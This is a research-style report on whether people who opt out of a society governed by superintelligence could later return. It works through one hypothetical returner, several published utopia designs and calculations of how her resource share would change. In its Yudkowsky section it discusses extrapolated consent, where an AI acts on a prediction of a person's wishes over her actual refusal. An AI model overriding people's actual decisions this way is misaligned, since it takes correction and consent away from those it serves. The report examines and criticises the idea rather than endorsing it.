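# Whether people who opt out can later rejoin a world transformed by superintelligence

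## What it would mean to opt out and come back

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work. Some people who think about what to do with such a system expect it to govern a society, or at least guarantee the society's rules. Some of their plans would let people decline and go on living much as people do now. The question is what happens if those people, or their children, later change their minds.

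In this report, the transformed society is the one that accepts superintelligent AI and the enhancement, institutions and growth that come with it. The governing AI is the system or systems that run or guarantee that society, together with the institutions around them. Enhancement means a lasting change to body or mind that raises a person's abilities above the present human range, including running a mind on a computer. An outsider is a person who has opted out and stays out, and a returner is an outsider who later asks to join.

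Nobody has ever opted out of a world transformed by superintelligence, so all the evidence on returning to one is indirect. It consists of published designs, calculations, philosophical arguments, laws on returning after an opt-out, histories of groups that joined a changed society late, and measurements of people who learned or adopted something late.

### Why anyone would refuse an AI that works

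It is easy to see why someone would refuse a cruel or careless AI, but harder to see why they would refuse one that does what its designers hoped. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a well-known sketch of such an AI. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without giving him what he wanted. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wanted his "volition", and proposes that a superintelligence work out the volition of humankind as a whole, meaning what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would model people's minds, estimate what they would want after those changes, and act where the results strongly agree. Under his original rules, agreement depends on how firm a wish is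 as well as how many people share it, so a firm wish of 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a muddled preference of 60 per cent. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about.

He meant this as a starting procedure, which could then be rewritten or abolished according to humanity's extrapolated wishes. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, presents it as a goal for people already extremely confident that they can aim a superintelligence at complicated targets, and warns against trying it with a first AI.

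Yudkowsky himself gives most of the reasons for refusing the result. He thinks something about the future is guaranteed to horrify people alive today, precisely because things will get better. He compares us to an American of 1800 who sees the America of 2000. Even an abolitionist, glad that slavery had ended, would probably recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea. He guesses that we could be shocked in turn by the end of private property, or by the uploading of everyone's mind to computers "whether they like it or not". Moral progress and a terrible mistake may look much the same to people today, so a person who refuses out of horror could be mistaken, like the abolitionist, or right.

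She might not get a helpful explanation, either. Yudkowsky grades extrapolated wishes by their distance from a person's present self. She would readily agree with a short-distance wish once someone explained it to her, but she would need long education and argument before a medium-distance wish seemed obvious. She would find a long-distance wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky also guesses that an AI of this kind would harm people by arguing with them, or even by showing them its reasoning. If he is right, she would have to take a lot on trust.

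Christian Rovner, whose questions Yudkowsky prints and answers, was troubled by the risk of coercion, since a majority of extrapolated wishes could override a minority. Yudkowsky asked whether he wanted a minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over people who do not share it. Rovner replied that he wanted it to have power only over the minority themselves, which is more or less the outsider's claim. Yudkowsky answers that humanity can start with a collective procedure and later switch to one in which each person's wishes govern that person's life. He thinks it cannot switch from the individual procedure to the collective one, so a mistake in the individual version would last forever. He concedes that if the libertarians are right, his design is wrong. His design therefore contains no right to opt out at the start. A right to opt out or to return would exist only if humanity's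 extrapolated wishes turned out to favour it.

The main question is what counts as agreement. Yudkowsky says that between humans, a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees has settled the matter. But he allows the AI to give a person's predictable future horror more weight than her present decision. This is a form of extrapolated consent, which replaces a person's actual agreement with a prediction that she would agree if she were better informed and more reflective. Someone who thinks her actual "no" should be enough will want to opt out, however good the prediction is. Yudkowsky would not call her opinion an error for that reason, since he claims no moral authority for the result and says he would feel no obligation to change his own views to match it. However, her freedom to disagree with the system would not by itself allow her to leave it.

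By late 2026, the argument had also become an ordinary political one. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that AI companies are trying to replace people with machines and that no one voted for this or would. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". Neither Lovely nor Altman was discussing opting out, but anyone who shares their objection has a reason to stay outside that better medicine and more money would not remove.

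### A woman who leaves at 30 and asks to return at 60

Suppose Joan opts out at 30 and settles in a region where people keep roughly the medicine, schools and courts of the year she left. At 60 she asks to come back, perhaps because she is ill or has changed her mind. Whether she can depends on which of three things "coming back" means.

The least of them is admission, which means that the transformed society lets her enter and live there. An official or the governing AI could approve this in an afternoon, though they may set entry terms, such as a fee, a waiting period, training or enhancement. Even admission requires somebody to keep an entrance open for thirty years when hardly anyone uses it.

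Participation is harder. It means being able to understand, communicate, work and decide with the people already inside, and no official can grant it. It depends on what Joan can learn at 60, whether she accepts enhancement, and how much effort the others make to stay understandable to someone like her.

Equal standing means holding the same rights, voice and claim on resources as those who joined at the start. Like admission, it can be granted by a decision alone, but carrying out that decision takes more resources. Either the others give something up for a latecomer, or somebody has kept a reserved share, a stock of resources set aside for outsiders that a returner can still claim.

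The grades are ordered from less to more, but a person can have some without others. A newborn citizen today has legal rights but takes part in nothing. A skilled foreigner on a temporary visa may do excellent work among colleagues who understand her perfectly, but have no vote. Joan could end up in either position.

Joan's thirty years away would separate her from the others in three ways. First, their minds may have changed. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, says it is probably possible to improve human cognitive functions across the board. He also considers uploading a mind almost certainly possible in principle, though probably not within the five to ten years after powerful AI that he discusses, a much shorter period than Joan's absence.

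Institutions change too. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five, ten or twenty years no human will understand finance, politics or science, although there will still be "clouds and trees and cats". If even people who had been there all along couldn't understand these things, Joan would have little hope of catching up by reading. Yudkowsky imagines an alternative, a future with few enough background rules for people to learn them all in reasonable time, and he thinks it would be easier to understand than any modern legal system. But he leaves this out of his starting procedure, partly because it is a guess about what people will want, so designers could aim for it but Joan can't count on it.

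By the time someone returns, the people who stayed may already have divided up the land, energy and computing power. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns of an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting" that might be very hard to leave. He is writing about displaced workers, but a person who opted out is in an even weaker position unless someone has been managing her share, because an unmanaged share can shrink to almost nothing relative to a fast-growing economy.

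Enhanced minds mainly make it harder for people who return to participate, allocated resources mainly make it harder for them to have equal standing, and unfamiliar institutions do both. These problems need different remedies. A society can give Joan money on the day she arrives, but she would still lack thirty years of practice.

Now suppose Joan had a son at 35, and he asks to join at 25, in the same year as his mother. He is a descendant entrant, a person born among outsiders who asks to join but never chose to opt out. Even if it is fair to tell Joan that she made her choice, that argument doesn't apply to him. He may find the move easier because he is young, or harder because he has no memory of the society his mother left. If the outsiders live behind a firewall, a barrier that keeps out information about the transformed society, he may barely know what he is asking for.

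Yudkowsky's proposal would also treat Joan's wishes differently from her son's. As Arbital describes it, the extrapolation covers only people alive when it happens. It includes very young children and uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI, on the grounds that they will be present in the future and that it is wrong to ignore the wishes of living people who lack power. Joan's wishes would therefore count even though she wants no part of the outcome, while her son, born later, would depend on what others wished for him. A commenter on the article says that a person with many children might claim weight for future generations, and sees no boundary so obvious that people could not reasonably argue for another.

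### Amodei's opt-out problem

The published worry closest to Joan's case is what Amodei calls "the opt-out problem" in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He is concerned about people in rich and poor countries who turn down the benefits of AI, and compares them with the anti-vaccine movement and the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. He fears a feedback loop in which the people least able to make good decisions refuse the technologies that would improve their decisions. With their judgment no better, they would refuse the next offer too and fall further behind everyone who accepted. The result would be an ever-increasing gap and possibly a "dystopian underclass".

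He does not think it is ethical to coerce anyone, which leaves persuading people by improving their scientific understanding, perhaps with AI's help. He is still fairly hopeful. He thinks anti-technology movements have been "more bark than bite", because most people eventually adopt a technology when the choice is an individual one. The technologies that opposition has held back, such as nuclear power, tend to be ones that people decide on collectively. He suspects that the opt-out problem will "peter out over time", though he adds that those who are behind won't fully catch up, at least in the first few years.

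Amodei states this as a worry, without measuring the loop or its fading, and the hopeful part rests on a broad remark about history. The loop also depends on poor judgment being what makes people refuse, which looks doubtful. Rovner's objection to coercion and Lovely's complaint about democracy are not symptoms of poor judgment. A weaker version does not need that assumption, though. Whatever Joan's reasons were at 30, at 60 she has to use an unaided mind and probably old information to decide whether to return to a society that has become harder to understand every year.

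The fact that most people eventually adopt a new technology is reassuring only if adopting it late has few disadvantages. That is true of mobile phones, because a latecomer can simply buy the current model. It is unclear whether someone could join a society transformed by superintelligence as easily.

The paragraph was still on Amodei's site in September 2026. He uses the word "underclass" again in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), for people whom AI pushes out of work because it overtakes lower levels of intellectual ability first. Those people did not opt out, so if he is right, staying in does not guarantee keeping up, and "equal standing" for Joan could mean equality with insiders who have fallen behind.

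*Policy on the AI Exponential* does not mention individuals who decline AI, but Amodei does consider countries that join late. He wants democracies to form a coalition around AI, admit other states as they become ready to meet its standards, and make clear the disadvantages of staying out. He writes that a nation only three years behind its rival in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

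On 25 November 2026 he came close to the subject again, in a post on X denying that he wants humans to "surrender human free will" to AI. According to Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?*, he added that people should still be able to choose to do certain activities themselves, even where AI does them more efficiently. That would protect someone inside the transformed society who likes to drive her own car, but it does nothing for someone who left altogether and is now asking to come back.

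## What published designs say about return

Several writers have described futures in which people who refuse superintelligence get a place to live. Most of these descriptions are posts on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, and most of their review has come from readers' comments. Nobody has tested any of them, even on a small scale. They are still worth reading closely because anyone who designs such a place either decides whether residents can leave or overlooks the question.

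If Joan left at 30 and asks to return at 60, a design needs to settle whether and when she is eligible to return, who starts the process, what she knows about the transformed society by then, what anyone has kept for her, and who enforces the rules.

### A door that stays open for life

The most generous proposal permanently offers people a choice between a traditional path and an enhanced one. People on the traditional path keep an unmodified body and a natural lifespan, while the AI supplies food, shelter, health care and energy and protects them from catastrophe. They may switch to the enhanced path at any time before they die. Nobody revives them after death unless they agreed to it beforehand. People on the enhanced path may also switch to the traditional one, but only with partial success, because some biological enhancements are hard to reverse.

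Under this rule, Joan only has to ask to switch. She needs nobody's permission and faces no penalty for having waited. Because people can switch so late, they don't have to rush into enhancement at 30 for fear of missing out. But the rule doesn't help someone who dies suddenly, so anyone counting on a late switch would be wise to sign the consent to revival early.

The rule admits Joan, and the enhancement that comes with admission would help her participate. But the rule does not determine whether she would have the same vote or claim on resources as people who had been inside for thirty years.

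One objection is that the traditional path will slowly empty. A defender can't dismiss this as people simply showing what they prefer, because each person's choice can affect what staying is like for others. Suppose half of Joan's town crosses over. The school loses its teachers and she loses most of her friends, so she has less reason to stay, although her opinion of enhancement hasn't changed. The last people to cross might have preferred a full town to either crossing or staying in an emptied one.

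### Worlds built to stay closed

*When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, by the LessWrong user KH, describes a galaxy with nearly the opposite rule. "Fooming" is forum slang for an AI improving itself very fast, and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the whole range of intellectual work that people do. KH asks anyone who starts this kind of self-improvement to make sure that every person now alive can choose to live in a galaxy where AGI is banned forever, except for an AI that enforces the ban. That AI would probably have to stay more capable than the galaxy's inhabitants for as long as they exist, so it is unclear who could keep it to its task.

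People who choose the galaxy wake up on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible, with institutions adapted to the absence of everyone who stayed behind. Nothing from the rest of the universe may affect them, and they probably should not be able to observe it either. KH suggests putting the galaxy so far from other intelligent activity that the expansion of the universe keeps any sign of that activity from reaching it, though the settlers might have to spend a long time frozen first. Nobody from outside intervenes, even if the inhabitants are about to kill themselves with an engineered pathogen or set up a vast torturing operation.

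Joan could not return from such a place. The expansion that keeps her from seeing the others would also carry them out of her reach, so the separation would last even if everyone on both sides wanted to end it. But KH offers this only as an example, and people could in principle reopen a galaxy that was closed by a rule rather than by expansion.

KH protects the first choice more carefully than any later one. Before anyone asks Joan whether she wants to go, AI should have influenced her thinking as little as possible, and someone should reverse any manipulation that has already happened. Ideally, she would answer as the person she was before AGI. But nobody asks her again at 60, and nobody ever asks her son, because the proposal gives the choice to each current human and he is born later.

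In one variant the ban ends after 100 or 1,000 years. KH gives two reasons for considering this. People might eventually want AI in their history, after thinking about it for much longer, and it is easier to define a ban that will make sense for a century than one that will make sense forever. The variant does little for Joan, who would be 130 when the shorter ban ended. It also ends the ban for everyone at once, so a neighbour who still wanted an AI-free life would lose it. The inhabitants could then build or invite AI, but they would not automatically regain contact with the society their ancestors had left.

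Other variants let AI do a little more, such as preventing unwanted deaths, reviving the dead in a place with no contact with the galaxy, or maintaining a system through which the inhabitants jointly request new services. The request system comes closest to a way out, since the inhabitants could ask for one, but someone in Joan's position would need the others to join her request. KH expresses caution about all these additions because each would change human life a great deal, and people would need time to work out how to live with it.

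KH does not expect any of this to happen. KH says that people should not start such a process, and puts the chance that everyone now alive ends up controlling even a small personal share of the universe at under 1 per cent. The proposal is mainly meant to make people who trust a self-improving AI picture a specific, difficult promise that the AI would have to keep for trillions of years. KH also mostly accepts the criticism that an AI able to keep this promise could offer people something better. Similar reasoning applies to return, since an AI that can guard a galaxy for trillions of years could presumably also answer a request to leave it. So the proposal lacks an exit by choice or oversight, rather than because of technical limits.

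A commenter on the post imagined humanity splitting into a million or a billion galaxies according to how much AI each person could tolerate, and thought humanity would lose its unity. The commenter wanted something between perfect isolation and dragging everyone "kicking and screaming into the future", but didn't say what it would look like.

*Sanctuary for Humans* proposes walling off the Earth or the Solar System and reserving it forever for humans only, so that everyone now alive has somewhere to stay. The worry is that people who fear being replaced will find it hard to reason well about what to do with the rest of the universe, and so will reject any future without humans, even a better one. A guaranteed refuge would remove that threat, and it might take up one star system out of a septillion (a 1 followed by 24 zeros).

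The post contains no rule about leaving the refuge for the wider society, which weakens its argument a little. If Joan knows that the refuge will shut her and her children out of everything else for good, she still has a strong personal stake in what happens outside and isn't reasoning freely about it. The restriction to humans could also keep her from returning if she left, accepted enhancement and regretted it, because the people guarding the refuge might no longer count her as human.

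In the comments, two readers argued about something closer to return. One thought every individual should have a say over a share of the universe. The other asked how anyone could hand a galaxy's resources to a person who believes that stars are fake. A good driver can reach her destination however the car's controls are laid out, but if she presses buttons at random, the designer of the controls in effect decides where she ends up. The first reader replied that having a say need not mean full control, and that becoming smarter should be an early option. In this reader's view, people who were incompetent at the start should keep the right to decide in detail later, and meanwhile they could rent out computing power they had no use for.

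This would suit Joan rather well, because somebody would keep her share working while she was away, and her control over it would grow as she learned. But the critic also objected that making someone trustworthy with so much power might change them so much that they would no longer be the same person. If that happened to Joan during an entry term meant to prepare her for her share, the share would go to a different person.

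### Moving up at death

*Stratified Utopia* (2025) proposes a design in which outsiders don't have to ask to rejoin. Most people, it argues, have "mundane" values, such as going to parties and raising children, and some also have "exotic" ones, such as maximising the total wellbeing in the universe. It proposes devoting the resources near Earth to the mundane values and the distant galaxies to the exotic ones, in ten concentric levels.

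At Level 0, people live much as they do today, but without extreme poverty or factory farming. They still drive to school and work ordinary jobs. People live for centuries at Level 2, customise their bodies completely at Level 4, and live in computer simulations at Level 6. The minds at Level 7 are no longer human, and Level 9 may contain nobody who can be harmed or helped.

The case for the division is a bargain that the author works out with a small model. Let *x* be the fraction of nearby resources that goes to exotic values, and *y* the fraction of distant resources that does. The two sides then score:

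- mundane values: 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*)
- exotic values: *x* + 100*y*

The mundane side values nearby resources a hundred times more than distant ones, and the exotic side has the opposite preference. If they split both kinds equally, each side scores 50.5. If the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything distant, each scores 100. Two standard theories of bargaining lead to this second division. Nash's solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

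Returning is difficult in this model because the bargain depends on people near Earth caring very little about distant resources, and the wishes of someone who wants to return have changed. If Joan decides at 60 that she wants the kind of life the distant galaxies support, her side will already have traded those galaxies away. The author similarly warns that a whole group that comes to care more about a resource will try to capture it, regardless of what it agreed to earlier.

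The author gives the whole arrangement odds of about 5 per cent, by multiplying four guesses:

- 75 per cent that resources go to whoever values them most
- 50 per cent that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the division happens
- 45 per cent that they still want different resources at that point
- 30 per cent that the division lasts

The product is 0.0506. The author calls the multiplication naive and, in a reply to a reader, widens the result to "maybe 5-10%". The figure covers only the division of resources. The rules for moving people between levels, which are in an appendix, would also have to take effect, so the chance that someone like Joan would ever benefit from them is lower.

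Those rules begin with firewalls that hide the higher levels from the lower ones. By most standards of welfare, people at the lower levels have worse lives, and they don't know that anything better exists. The author finds this unjust and suggests that when people at Levels 0 to 6 die, they move to a higher level if they would endorse this on reflection. A person who believes death should be final would stay dead. The others would get a new physical life at one of Levels 1 to 5, or an uploaded one at Level 6 or 7.

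Suppose Joan's region is at Level 0 and she falls ill at 60. A cure exists elsewhere, but she cannot ask for it because the firewall keeps her from hearing of it. She dies, and her son buries her. Then she wakes up among people who live for centuries. She never agreed to this. The decision rests on extrapolated consent, a prediction that she would have agreed, which may or may not be enough to justify it. The proposal does not specify who would make the prediction. The timing is also hard on her son, who will believe she is gone until he dies himself, and even then he may be moved to a different level.

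One reader complained that the author had started with an attractive future and then looked for arguments that it would happen. The reader said that the author described the levels in detail without clearly explaining how they would come about, and that a real war would probably end with one winner taking everything. The author agreed that starting from the most desirable future was a poor method. The reader also pointed out that some people's utopias are unbearable to others. Someone who sees the natural world as full of suffering cannot easily compromise with someone who finds a fully AI-managed environment torture. The author answered that people most troubled by suffering in nature usually care far more about the distant universe than about Earth. But the author had no good answer for someone whose only wish is that no suffering exist on Earth, so Level 0 would be safe only as long as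 nobody powerful held that wish.

### Backups and escape hatches

People may be more willing to join a changed society if they can undo the decision. Readers discussed this in the comments on *everything is okay*, utopian fiction by Tamsin in which a trustworthy superintelligence called Elua looks after everyone. One reader asked what should happen to people who modify their own minds until they go insane and suffer terribly. Tamsin would let people try things by default and restore them from a backup if they suffered too much.

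The reader wanted to choose three trusted people instead, such as a partner, a mother and a best friend, who could agree to restore an earlier snapshot of the person's mind. Someone might wake the snapshot to cast the deciding vote. Tamsin asked what would happen if the three disagreed while the person went on suffering, and added that even a past self is a third party. The reader conceded that requiring two votes out of three might be better than requiring unanimity, but still preferred friends to an AI less trustworthy than Elua because the reader distrusted centralised power.

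They were talking about people who had already accepted enhancement, but a backup would also make joining late less risky. At 60, Joan might accept an enhancement she could completely reverse, even if she would refuse a permanent one. Going back would erase everything she had learned since the backup. She would also need a rule about whose regret counts. Tamsin mentions a friend who took LSD, had a very bad time for the rest of the day, and was later glad to have tried it. Tamsin thinks the friend would have strongly disagreed on the day itself. If Joan's first months inside were miserable, an early vote on whether to restore her might have a different result from a late one.

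The future that Tamsin prefers allows copies of existing people but no children, so it has no counterpart to Joan's son. Tamsin left children out because the rules for them were too hard to work out. A reader objected that many people who want families would be forced to go without. Tamsin accepted this for people whom no substitute could satisfy, but thought Elua might find a way to make children possible.

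Yudkowsky also wanted mistakes to be reversible, but by humanity as a whole. Where humanity's course is not yet predictable, he writes, the system should "leave options open, waiting for our decision". He means a collective decision. What he calls the escape hatch is also collective, letting humanity's extrapolated wishes replace the system or shut it down. He also expects people to eventually grow wise enough for their direct votes to replace the AI's predictions. He does not discuss an individual who opts out and later returns.

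That omission fits his approach of leaving extra rules to humanity's later judgment, because he thinks they are often harder to remove than to add. This protects everyone from a badly written right of return, but Joan would have no right to return until people added one.

He comes closest to setting entry terms when he discusses children. He suggests that future people might require immature minds to grow up first, much as a 6-year-old would have to reach 18 before deciding what to do next. If the transformed society came to see unenhanced adults the same way, it could require Joan to accept enhancement before recognizing her choice as valid, even if she chose to stay as she is.

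### Asking to join something hidden

People who opt out cannot ask to join a society that a firewall hides from them, but knowing about it may spoil the life they chose. *Stratified Utopia* gives several reasons for hiding it. People at the lower levels want a recognisable human life and would not enjoy living in a science-fiction story. Their ordinary concerns might feel trivial beside events in distant galaxies. Beings at the higher levels might also interfere by offering trades or arguments, or simply by letting people know they exist.

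This is plausible but speculative. A village doctor might well lose heart if she knew that a machine a day's journey away could cure all her patients. She might also carry on, as amateur musicians do even though recordings are everywhere. The author offers no evidence about which reaction would be more common.

A firewall would also affect Joan and her son differently. Unless somebody erased her memory, Joan would know there was a society to return to, although her knowledge of it would be thirty years out of date. She could tell her son about it, and he could tell his children, who might not believe him. The concealment would become complete only after several generations, so the people most fully deprived of the option to join would be those who never chose to give it up.

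Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, asks how open the borders between communities should be. He builds on the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that utopia would consist of many different communities, and he sorts possible futures by how well each community preserves its culture and how easily people and ideas cross its boundaries. If ideas cross too easily, one aggressive culture could take over all the others, but if nothing crosses, people can't leave their community or join another. He thinks complete closure would be moderately good if every community were good and everyone were already in the one they wanted, though it would still have a dystopian element because nobody could move later. He wants a boundary open enough for free movement and moral progress but protected against a hostile takeover. KH's sealed galaxy fails this test, and *Stratified Utopia* mostly passes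 it only for people who have died.

Ramsahoye puts the movement of people and information on a single scale. The conflict over firewalls is easier to manage if a society controls the two separately. It could keep out broadcasts, advertising and uninvited arguments, but run an office where anyone can ask what lies outside and apply to leave. Everyone would know the office existed, but only those who went there would learn the details. This would not satisfy someone who thinks that merely knowing a higher level exists is harmful, but it would let Joan ask about the outside. The office would also have to answer honestly. Ramsahoye warns that, in the extreme, states could use AI to produce members whose values match the state's by design, and then nobody would want to leave, however open the border was.

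*In the infinite game there is no win condition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a stranger solution for someone who wants to be a medieval peasant for trillions of years. That life pauses from time to time so the person can consider it from a wider and better-informed point of view, then choose it again or reject it. If they choose it again, they resume the peasant's life with no memory of the interruption. Unlike extrapolated consent, this gets an answer from the actual person, and the knowledge doesn't spoil the peasant's life because they forget it when they return.

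The interruption would have to be long because, as Yudkowsky points out, some wishes make sense only after long education. A peasant who has been awake for an hour will not understand the alternative. After ten years of study she might, but she would then be a very different person from the one who is supposed to return to the fields, and she might reasonably see going back as the end of her own life. The arrangement also needs an authority that can interrupt people's lives and edit their memories at will, a much greater power than keeping out the news. That authority could falsify the peasant's answer without her ever finding out.

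### Whether a copy's entry is a return

Two of the designs avoid the choice between staying and going by copying the person. In *Stratified Utopia*, someone could split into two copies at several points in life, with one staying at the lower level and the other moving up. In KH's variant, the person is copied at the start, and one copy goes to the AGI-free galaxy while the other stays in the world with AI.

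Suppose Joan makes KH's choice at 30. By 60, the Joan who stayed in the transformed society has thirty years of friends, enhancements and property there. Her presence does not count as a return for the Joan in the galaxy, because the Joan who stayed never left. If the Joan in the galaxy were ill and could somehow ask to come back, an official might tell her that she was already there. She would be right to object, because the other Joan's good health does nothing for her illness.

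Copying her at 60 comes closer. The new copy would remember her life outside, her son and her decision to come back, and it would have the same thirty years to catch up on. Before the copying, Joan could reasonably say that one of her two futures lay inside. Afterwards, one Joan would still be outside and ill. Whether this counts as a return depends on why she asked. If she wanted someone with her memories to find out how history had turned out, the copy can do that. If she wanted treatment, or wanted to see her sister again, the Joan who stays behind gets neither. A 60-year-old is more likely to ask for reasons like these, so copying her is a poor substitute for letting her in.

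*Stratified Utopia* describes people with mundane values as caring about physical matter and not just the pattern of computation. This creates an additional problem, because these people are the most likely both to live at Level 0 and to say that an uploaded copy isn't them. A physical copy might persuade more of them. Uploading someone at death avoids leaving the original alive alongside the copy, but a person who doubts that an upload is really her would still expect to die.

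One reader asked the author whether people who wanted to live forever or have a mechanical body would have to leave Earth. The author thought they would, unless their neighbours didn't mind immortal robots. The author also imagined everyone staying on Earth while millions of their copies lived in space. An agreement to keep the Earth copies as traditional humans would then affect only a tiny fraction of each person's copies, which would suit someone who cares about all her copies equally. But behind a firewall, her copy on Earth would not know that the others existed.

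### The designs side by side

| Design | Who may return, and when | Who starts it | What outsiders know | What is reserved for them | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door open for life | Anyone on the traditional path, until death | The outsider | That the enhanced path exists | Food, shelter, health care, energy and protection | The AI, which may override people only to prevent irreversible harm |
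| KH's AGI-free galaxy | Nobody; in some variants the ban ends for everyone after 100 or 1,000 years | Nobody; in those variants, a fixed date | Probably nothing after they leave | A galaxy, perhaps more if many people go | An AI limited to enforcing the ban |
| *Sanctuary for Humans* | No rule | No rule | No rule | The Earth or the Solar System, forever | Not specified |
| *Stratified Utopia* | People at Levels 0 to 6 who would endorse it, at death; or a copy, during life | Whoever predicts their wishes | Nothing about higher levels | Resources near Earth, held in common | Binding agreements, perhaps kept by an AI, and strong defences |
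| *everything is okay* | No rule for outsiders; people who altered their minds can go back to a backup | Elua, or trusted friends in one reader's version | No rule | No share; backups of earlier selves | Elua |
| Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition | No rule for individuals; humanity can change the whole system | Humanity's extrapolated wishes, and later its votes | Probably not the AI's reasoning | Nothing at the start | The AI, until humanity replaces it |

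## Calculations of what an absent person's share becomes

Most designs that reserve something for outsiders reserve a place, such as a galaxy, the Solar System or the resources near Earth. If Joan wants equal standing when she returns at 60, she also needs a claim on the economy she left. The size of that claim after thirty years depends on the rule that governs it, and rules that look similar when she leaves can produce results that differ a thousandfold when she returns.

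Suppose she leaves with an average share of the world's wealth when 8 billion people are alive. Let *g* be the economy's yearly growth rate and *t* the number of years she is away.

### Four rules for the same thirty years

The simplest rule is a fixed allowance. The transformed society promises Joan a set amount, adjusted for prices, so she can always buy what she could buy at 30. Everything around her grows in the meantime, and her share of the total is multiplied by

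1/(1 + *g*)^*t*

If the economy doubles every year (*g* = 1), Joan's share after 20 years is 1/2^20 of what it was, or about a millionth. No economy has ever grown that fast, but slower growth can also shrink the allowance to a tiny fraction of its original share. At 30 per cent a year, the economy becomes 2,620 times larger during her thirty years, and her share falls to 1/2,620 of what it was.

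She might rely on private savings instead. If they earn a yearly return *r*, her share is multiplied by

((1 + *r*)/(1 + *g*))^*t*

If an absent person's savings earn 5 per cent a year while the economy grows by 30 per cent a year, her savings grow to 4.3 times their original value over thirty years, but her share of the economy falls to about 1/600 of what it was.

Those two rates apply to someone with a poor investment. If an economy grows because owners reinvest their profits, the growth rate equals the return on capital times the fraction they reinvest, so the average return must be at least as high as the growth rate. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after automation, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect interest rates in a fully automated world to be many times higher than 5 per cent. Suppose capital returns 40 per cent a year and its owners reinvest three quarters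 of that, which gives the same 30 per cent growth. If Joan's money compounds untouched while she is away, her share becomes about nine times larger. If she draws half the return to live on, her share falls to about an eleventh of its original size.

Someone who opts out with good investments and low living expenses could return with a larger share of the world's wealth than she left with. But those investments would probably be mostly shares in the AI companies she wanted to get away from, and she may refuse to own them.

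Growth cannot erode Joan's share if a trust holds a fixed fraction of the whole economy for her, but keeping that fraction fixed is hard. The trust could buy a slice of everything and reinvest at the same rate as everyone else, but an ordinary index fund buys only companies listed on a stock exchange. Private firms held 8 per cent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now, according to Trammell and Patel, who expect the trend to continue because small investors cannot easily judge a firm whose value lies in secret technology. The trust would need a way to invest in those firms, or a law that tops it up every year. If the fraction belongs to outsiders as a group rather than to Joan alone, her part of it halves when the group doubles in size.

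The society could also divide everything equally among everyone alive and recompute the shares as the population changes. Joan then gets 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of minds that count. If minds can run on computers, *N* could rise very fast, since copying a mind would take far less time than raising a child. If *N* rises from 8 billion to 8 trillion, every share falls to a thousandth of its former size. If everyone has an equal vote, the weight of each vote would shrink in the same way.

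The table applies all four rules to one future, in which the economy grows by 30 per cent a year for thirty years and the number of minds rises a thousandfold.

| Rule | Joan's share of the total, compared with age 30 | What she can buy, compared with age 30 | Her wealth, compared with the average mind at her return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed allowance | 1/2,620 | The same | 0.38 times |
| Savings at 5 per cent | About 1/600 | 4.3 times as much | 1.65 times |
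| Fixed fraction in trust | The same | 2,620 times as much | 1,000 times |
| Equal shares per head | 1/1,000 | 2.6 times as much | Equal |

With savings at 5 per cent, Joan has lost almost all of her share but is still better off than the average mind, because the others have divided their growth among so many newcomers. With the trust, she is a thousand times richer than the average mind. People inside might reasonably ask why a woman who took no part in their society should own so much of it. Her moral claim is a separate question from the arithmetic. "The same share as those who joined at the start" and "the same share as everyone else" are the same only while the population stays constant.

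### What a reserve costs the people inside

Suppose a fraction *p* of the population opts out, and the society reserves a share for each of them equal to the 1 unit that each remaining person has. Without the reserve, each remaining person would have 1/(1 − *p*) units, so the reserve reduces their share by the fraction *p*. If 1 per cent of people opt out, each of the other 99 per cent has 1 per cent less than they would without the reserve.

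An economy growing 30 per cent a year makes up a loss of 1 per cent in about two weeks. The loss could be smaller if the trust lends out its resources while their owners are away, as a reader of *Sanctuary for Humans* suggested doing with unused computing power. But the loss grows with the number of people who leave. If half the population opted out, each insider would give up half of what they would have received if the insiders had taken everything.

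The people inside may not set aside a reserve even if it would take little of what they have. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum essay, describes a future in which AIs keep nearly all the matter within reach and leave humanity a "tiny sliver". A commenter answers with an analogy of Yudkowsky's: if AIs surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap to light the Earth would mean giving up about the same share of their resources as a billionaire giving away a couple of dollars, yet billionaires don't hand you a couple of dollars. Someone replies in the thread that there is a good deal of philanthropy, and that humanity as a whole is a more conspicuous cause than any particular group or person. This gives little comfort to a single returner like Joan. She would be safer if the society adopted a rule before she left, while the people who might opt out still had some say.

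### When wages stop being a way back

Someone who returns to an ordinary economy with nothing can at least get a job. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would remove this option and could make unequal ownership of wealth permanent.

They start from the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. Capital needed workers to use it, and a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. In developed countries, owners of capital have historically received between 20 and 40 per cent of total income. Once machines can do all the work, additional robots stay useful without additional workers, and capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent.

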